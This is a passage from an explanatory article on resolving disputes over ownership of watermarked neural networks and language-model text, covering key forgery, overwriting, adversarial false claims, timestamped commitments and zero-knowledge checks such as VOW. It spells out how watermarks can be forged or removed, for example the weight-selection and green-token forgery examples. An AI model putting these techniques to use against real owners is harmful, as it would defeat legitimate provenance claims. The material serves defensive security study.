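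EmMark's rule for choosing positions makes the forgery harder, but the rival can still choose the seed, the coefficients and the text used to measure activations.

Craver and colleagues suggested making the watermark depend on a hash of the original. A rival then needs the original to compute the watermark and the watermark to compute the original. However, *Watermarking schemes provably secure against copy and ambiguity attacks* reports that others broke both systems Craver and colleagues proposed. Adelsbach and Sadeghi explain a general weakness of such repairs. If the detector accepts one random attempt in a million, a rival can make a few million attempts.

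### Fitting a key to a finished model

Against a blind detector, the rival can forge the key instead of the original, which the detector doesn't use. Suppose the disputed model uses Uchida's scheme and its averaged weights are (0.35, −0.05, 0.05). The rival wants the signature 0, 1. A key row of (1, 2, −1) gives 0.2, which the detector reads as a 1, so the rival reverses the row's signs to get −0.2, which it reads as a 0. A second row of (2, −1, 1) gives 0.8, which is already a 1. The rival now has a key that matches the signature and hasn't changed any weights.

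*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* automates key forgery by freezing the model and training the key until it produces the chosen signature. The method achieved a 100% match against both Uchida's scheme and a later one, VoteMark. Trigger sets can also be forged, because anyone can show a model some strange images, write down its answers and claim to have planned them.

The paper's own scheme, NeuralMark, takes away the rival's freedom to choose. The owner draws a random key K and computes the signature with a cryptographic hash:

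b = H(K)

The signature also selects the weights. The software repeats b along the layer's list of weights and keeps only the weights where the bit is 1. It then does the same with the shorter list, for four rounds by default. Finally, it averages the remaining weights in groups and trains their projections onto K to match b, much as in Uchida's scheme.

Suppose a layer has 16 weights, the owner's signature is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the rival's is 0, 1, 1, 0. After one round, each side keeps eight weights, four of which they share. After two rounds, the owner has weights 1, 5, 9 and 13 and the rival has 3, 6, 11 and 14, so they share none. If the rival changes the key even slightly, the hash produces a new signature and a new selection of weights, so the rival cannot improve the key gradually.

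The key's hash should determine both the watermark bits and which weights they are read from. If the owner could choose the weights separately, a rival could take a simple key that reads one weight per bit, compute its hash, and then pick a positive weight for every 1 and a negative weight for every 0.

Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, restrict the choice of key by having a trusted authority issue each owner's key, so nobody can register one they designed to fit a particular model. They note that a public one-way function could replace the authority if all users agreed on it.

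### Testing NeuralMark

A rival can still try random keys, so NeuralMark needs a stricter threshold than a detector that only has to rule out accidental matches. At a threshold of 192 matches out of 256, a rival testing a billion keys per second would expect to find a key that passes within about seven weeks. NeuralMark requires 88.29%, or 227 matches, which a random key reaches with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, too low for any realistic search to succeed.

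The forging test is not very informative. Because the hash rules out gradual training, the researchers tried only ten random signatures, which matched 48.56% of the bits on one classifier and 49.41% on another, as expected by chance. The case for NeuralMark's resistance to forgery therefore depends on the hash function and the calculation above.

The overwriting test is more demanding. A rival trains a second watermark into the marked layers of an image classifier while retraining it on different photographs. The table shows how many of the owner's bits survived:

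| Rival's watermark strength | Learning rate | Accuracy of the NeuralMark classifier | Owner's bits: NeuralMark | Owner's bits: Uchida's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the owner's | 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 times the owner's | 0.001 | 93.09% | 100% | 53.90% |
| Same as the owner's | 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 73.04% |
| Same as the owner's | 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 62.10% |
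| Same as the owner's | 0.1 | 75.20% | 50.78% | 47.26% |

NeuralMark's signature fell below the threshold only when the attack also ruined the classifier. But the rival's watermark was fully readable in every case, so the stolen model carried two valid marks. The paper proposes that the owner show the judge a version with only the owner's mark. The rival can't produce a version with only the rival's mark without removing the owner's. This requires a judge whom both sides trust with their models and keys, and the paper assumes that one exists.

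### Dating the evidence

A simpler defence against forged originals is to prove which one existed first. Before shipping the first translator, the company combines its original model with a long random string, hashes the result and has a timestamping service date the hash. The hash, called a commitment, reveals nothing useful about the model, but the company can't later substitute a different file. It should commit to the key and the signature in the same way, and record the detector's settings and threshold so that it can't adjust them to fit a suspect model.

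The rival in the example can't compute (5, −5, 6, −2) until the marked copy is available, so the rival's commitment will have a later date. Adelsbach and Sadeghi conclude that if both sides can prove their dates, the watermarking scheme no longer has to prevent forged originals. They recommend a service that links its timestamps together, so that people don't have to trust the service as much.

A dated commitment proves that someone had certain data by a certain time, but not that they created it. If an employee takes the model and registers it before the company does, the employee has the earlier date. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* raises this objection to any rule that favours the first registration. Adelsbach and Sadeghi add that the loser of a dispute can refuse to pay by arguing that the winner is a cheat too.

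The company therefore needs evidence of how it made the model. Its full-precision model alone is weak evidence, because a rival can add random fractions to the forged integers and claim that they were quantised from the result. However, the real full-precision model should perform better than the quantised one, and the rival's probably would not. Training records and intermediate versions of the model would be harder to fake.

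Ownership is also harder to prove when a model is based on an open one. A rival could fit a key to the open model and register the key before the company releases a translator based on that model. If the company's training changed the weights only a little, the rival's key might match the translator and have the earlier registration date. The judge should therefore run both sides' detectors on the open model as well, because a mark already present there is not evidence of who made the translator.

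### False claims prepared in advance

With trigger sets, a dishonest claimant may not need a model related to the victim's. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the judge requires dated commitments, and describes an attack in which the claimant commits to false evidence before the victim's model exists.

A claimant can build a trigger set from adversarial examples, which are ordinary images with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Such images often fool other models trained for the same task. The claimant trains several models, adjusts 100 images until they mislead every model, and registers those images as the trigger set. If a competitor later trains a similar model independently, that model will probably make the same mistakes.

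On CIFAR-10, 94.3% of the false triggers counted as matches on an independent model with a different structure and different training data. The strictest of three thresholds for the method of Adi and colleagues was 48%. The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image recognition service, where 68.4% of the false triggers matched and the strictest threshold was 59%. Making the false triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the helper models.

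The calculation for random labels doesn't apply, because the claimant chose the images and answers to match. Liu and colleagues suggest the judge could check how the claimant generated the trigger set. But a cryptographic proof of the later steps can't show that the claimant picked the images honestly.

The attack doesn't cover watermarks in weights. A claimant can't predict the weights of a model that someone else will train from scratch, so a key registered before training should match only about half of the watermark's bits. A dated commitment to a key is therefore stronger evidence when the check is white-box than when it uses a trigger set.

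### Private and public checks

A trusted authority can run the detector in private, or the owner can publish everything needed for anyone to run it. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, an early 2019 design, shows the difficulty of public verification.

Hash functions turn the owner's digital signature into a small pattern of black and white pixels, its position in the image and a label. The owner then trains a classifier from scratch to ignore the pattern when its pixels have extreme values of 2,000 and −2,000, and to give that label when black and white are swapped. The authority accepts the mark if the model does each of these at least 80% of the time.

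The first requirement is meant to stop a rival from adding another mark. Under Adi and colleagues' method, a rival with 5,000 training images could add a second trigger set in at most ten passes through the data. The model then gave at least 93% of the rival's secret answers, and its normal accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. With the new design, adding a second pattern to a model that reads handwritten digits immediately reduced its accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Repairing the model took about ten times as much training as building a marked model from scratch.

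However, this protects only against a second mark. Anyone who learns the owner's pattern can remove the mark by briefly training the model to respond differently to that pattern, and a public check would reveal it to everyone. The paper's solution is to put several watermarks in the model and reveal one at a time, so that a hidden one remains for the next dispute. The owner has to add them all during the initial training, so the supply is limited.

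### What disclosure costs

Adelsbach and Sadeghi point out that judges in most earlier schemes receive enough information to remove the watermark. With EmMark, the judge would also receive an unmarked model. In a court case, the competitor's expert may also ask to examine the evidence, so the company should assume that the competitor will learn any key used in a dispute. The company can't change the mark in translators that it has sold and can't update.

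The company can limit the damage by disclosing only part of the mark. If it used an independent EmMark seed for each layer and committed to each seed separately, it could reveal three layers and keep the other 189 in OPT-2.7B secret. The probability of all 120 bits in those three layers matching by chance is at most 2⁻¹²⁰, which is low enough to rule out coincidence for practical purposes.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. In Adelsbach and Sadeghi's version, each side gives the judge dated commitments to its original, watermark and key. Each then proves that the detector finds the committed watermark in the disputed work. If both succeed, the earlier date wins, and the judge never sees either original. When they published this in 2003, they knew of only one detection scheme that met their definition.

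### VOW

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves a related problem for watermarked text. An organisation wants to know whether a confidential document came from a particular language model. Only the model's provider has the key, but the organisation doesn't want to show the provider its document or rely on the provider's word.

Like the mixture-of-experts watermark, this one favours "green" tokens, but a keyed function decides whether a token is green from the token itself and the two before it. On average, half of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and marked text has more. VOW lets the organisation find out which of its tokens are green without learning the key:

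1. Before using the watermark, the provider publishes a signed record with a public key and the exact rules of the detector.
2. The organisation turns each group of three tokens into a number h and disguises it by raising it to a random power r.
3. The provider raises the disguised number to its secret power k and returns the result, with a proof that k belongs to the published key.
4. The organisation checks the proof, removes r and obtains h^k, which determines whether the token is green.
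5. It counts the green tokens and runs the statistical test itself.

The arithmetic uses remainders. Suppose all numbers are remainders after division by 23, with h = 3, r = 4 and k = 5. The organisation sends 3⁴, which leaves 12. The provider returns 12⁵, which leaves 18. Raising this to the third power cancels r, because 4 × 3 = 12 and powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps. The result is 13, the same as 3⁵. The provider has seen only the 12, and the organisation hasn't learned k. (Real systems use far larger numbers, so that nobody can work out k by trial.)

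The provider can refuse to answer, but a false answer would make the proof fail. The organisation can also keep a record of the exchange. Anyone who later receives the document and this record can repeat the calculation without the provider's help.

At a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector flagged six of a million unmarked texts and 99.4% of marked texts with 200 tokens. It flagged fewer than 10% of the marked texts after another model had paraphrased them, even at a more lenient threshold.

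A positive result doesn't prove that the provider's model wrote the text. Luan and colleagues built forged texts by asking the service about possible next tokens and choosing a green one. With at most two candidates at each position, all 1,000 texts tested positive. The provider can't easily spot such queries because their content is disguised.

### Adapting VOW to model weights

VOW works only with detectors that use the key on one small item at a time. EmMark doesn't meet this requirement because its subtraction also needs the original model. LineageMark comes closer, because its key and each weight's position determine the weight's group and sign. A marketplace could disguise the positions, send them to the model's owner and add up the weights itself.

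This would probably be fast enough. VOW's computation takes 62 milliseconds for a 500-token text, so a layer with 6.5 million weights would take about 13 minutes at the same speed.

After one check, the marketplace would know each weight's group and sign, which is enough to remove the watermark. The marked positions are the same in every copy of the model with that key. In VOW, by contrast, an organisation learns which tokens are green in its own document, and the next document contains different ones.

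A version for weights would therefore have to hide the answers as well and reveal only the number of matching bits. The owner would need to prove the whole calculation correct, as in zero-knowledge detection, instead of proving each answer separately. The owner would also have to limit the number of checks, like any company that checks files for others.

If the marketplace is willing to send the suspicious file to the owner, the disguise is unnecessary. The owner then only has to prove that it ran the published detector with the committed key. For an informed detector, the proof would also have to cover the committed original.
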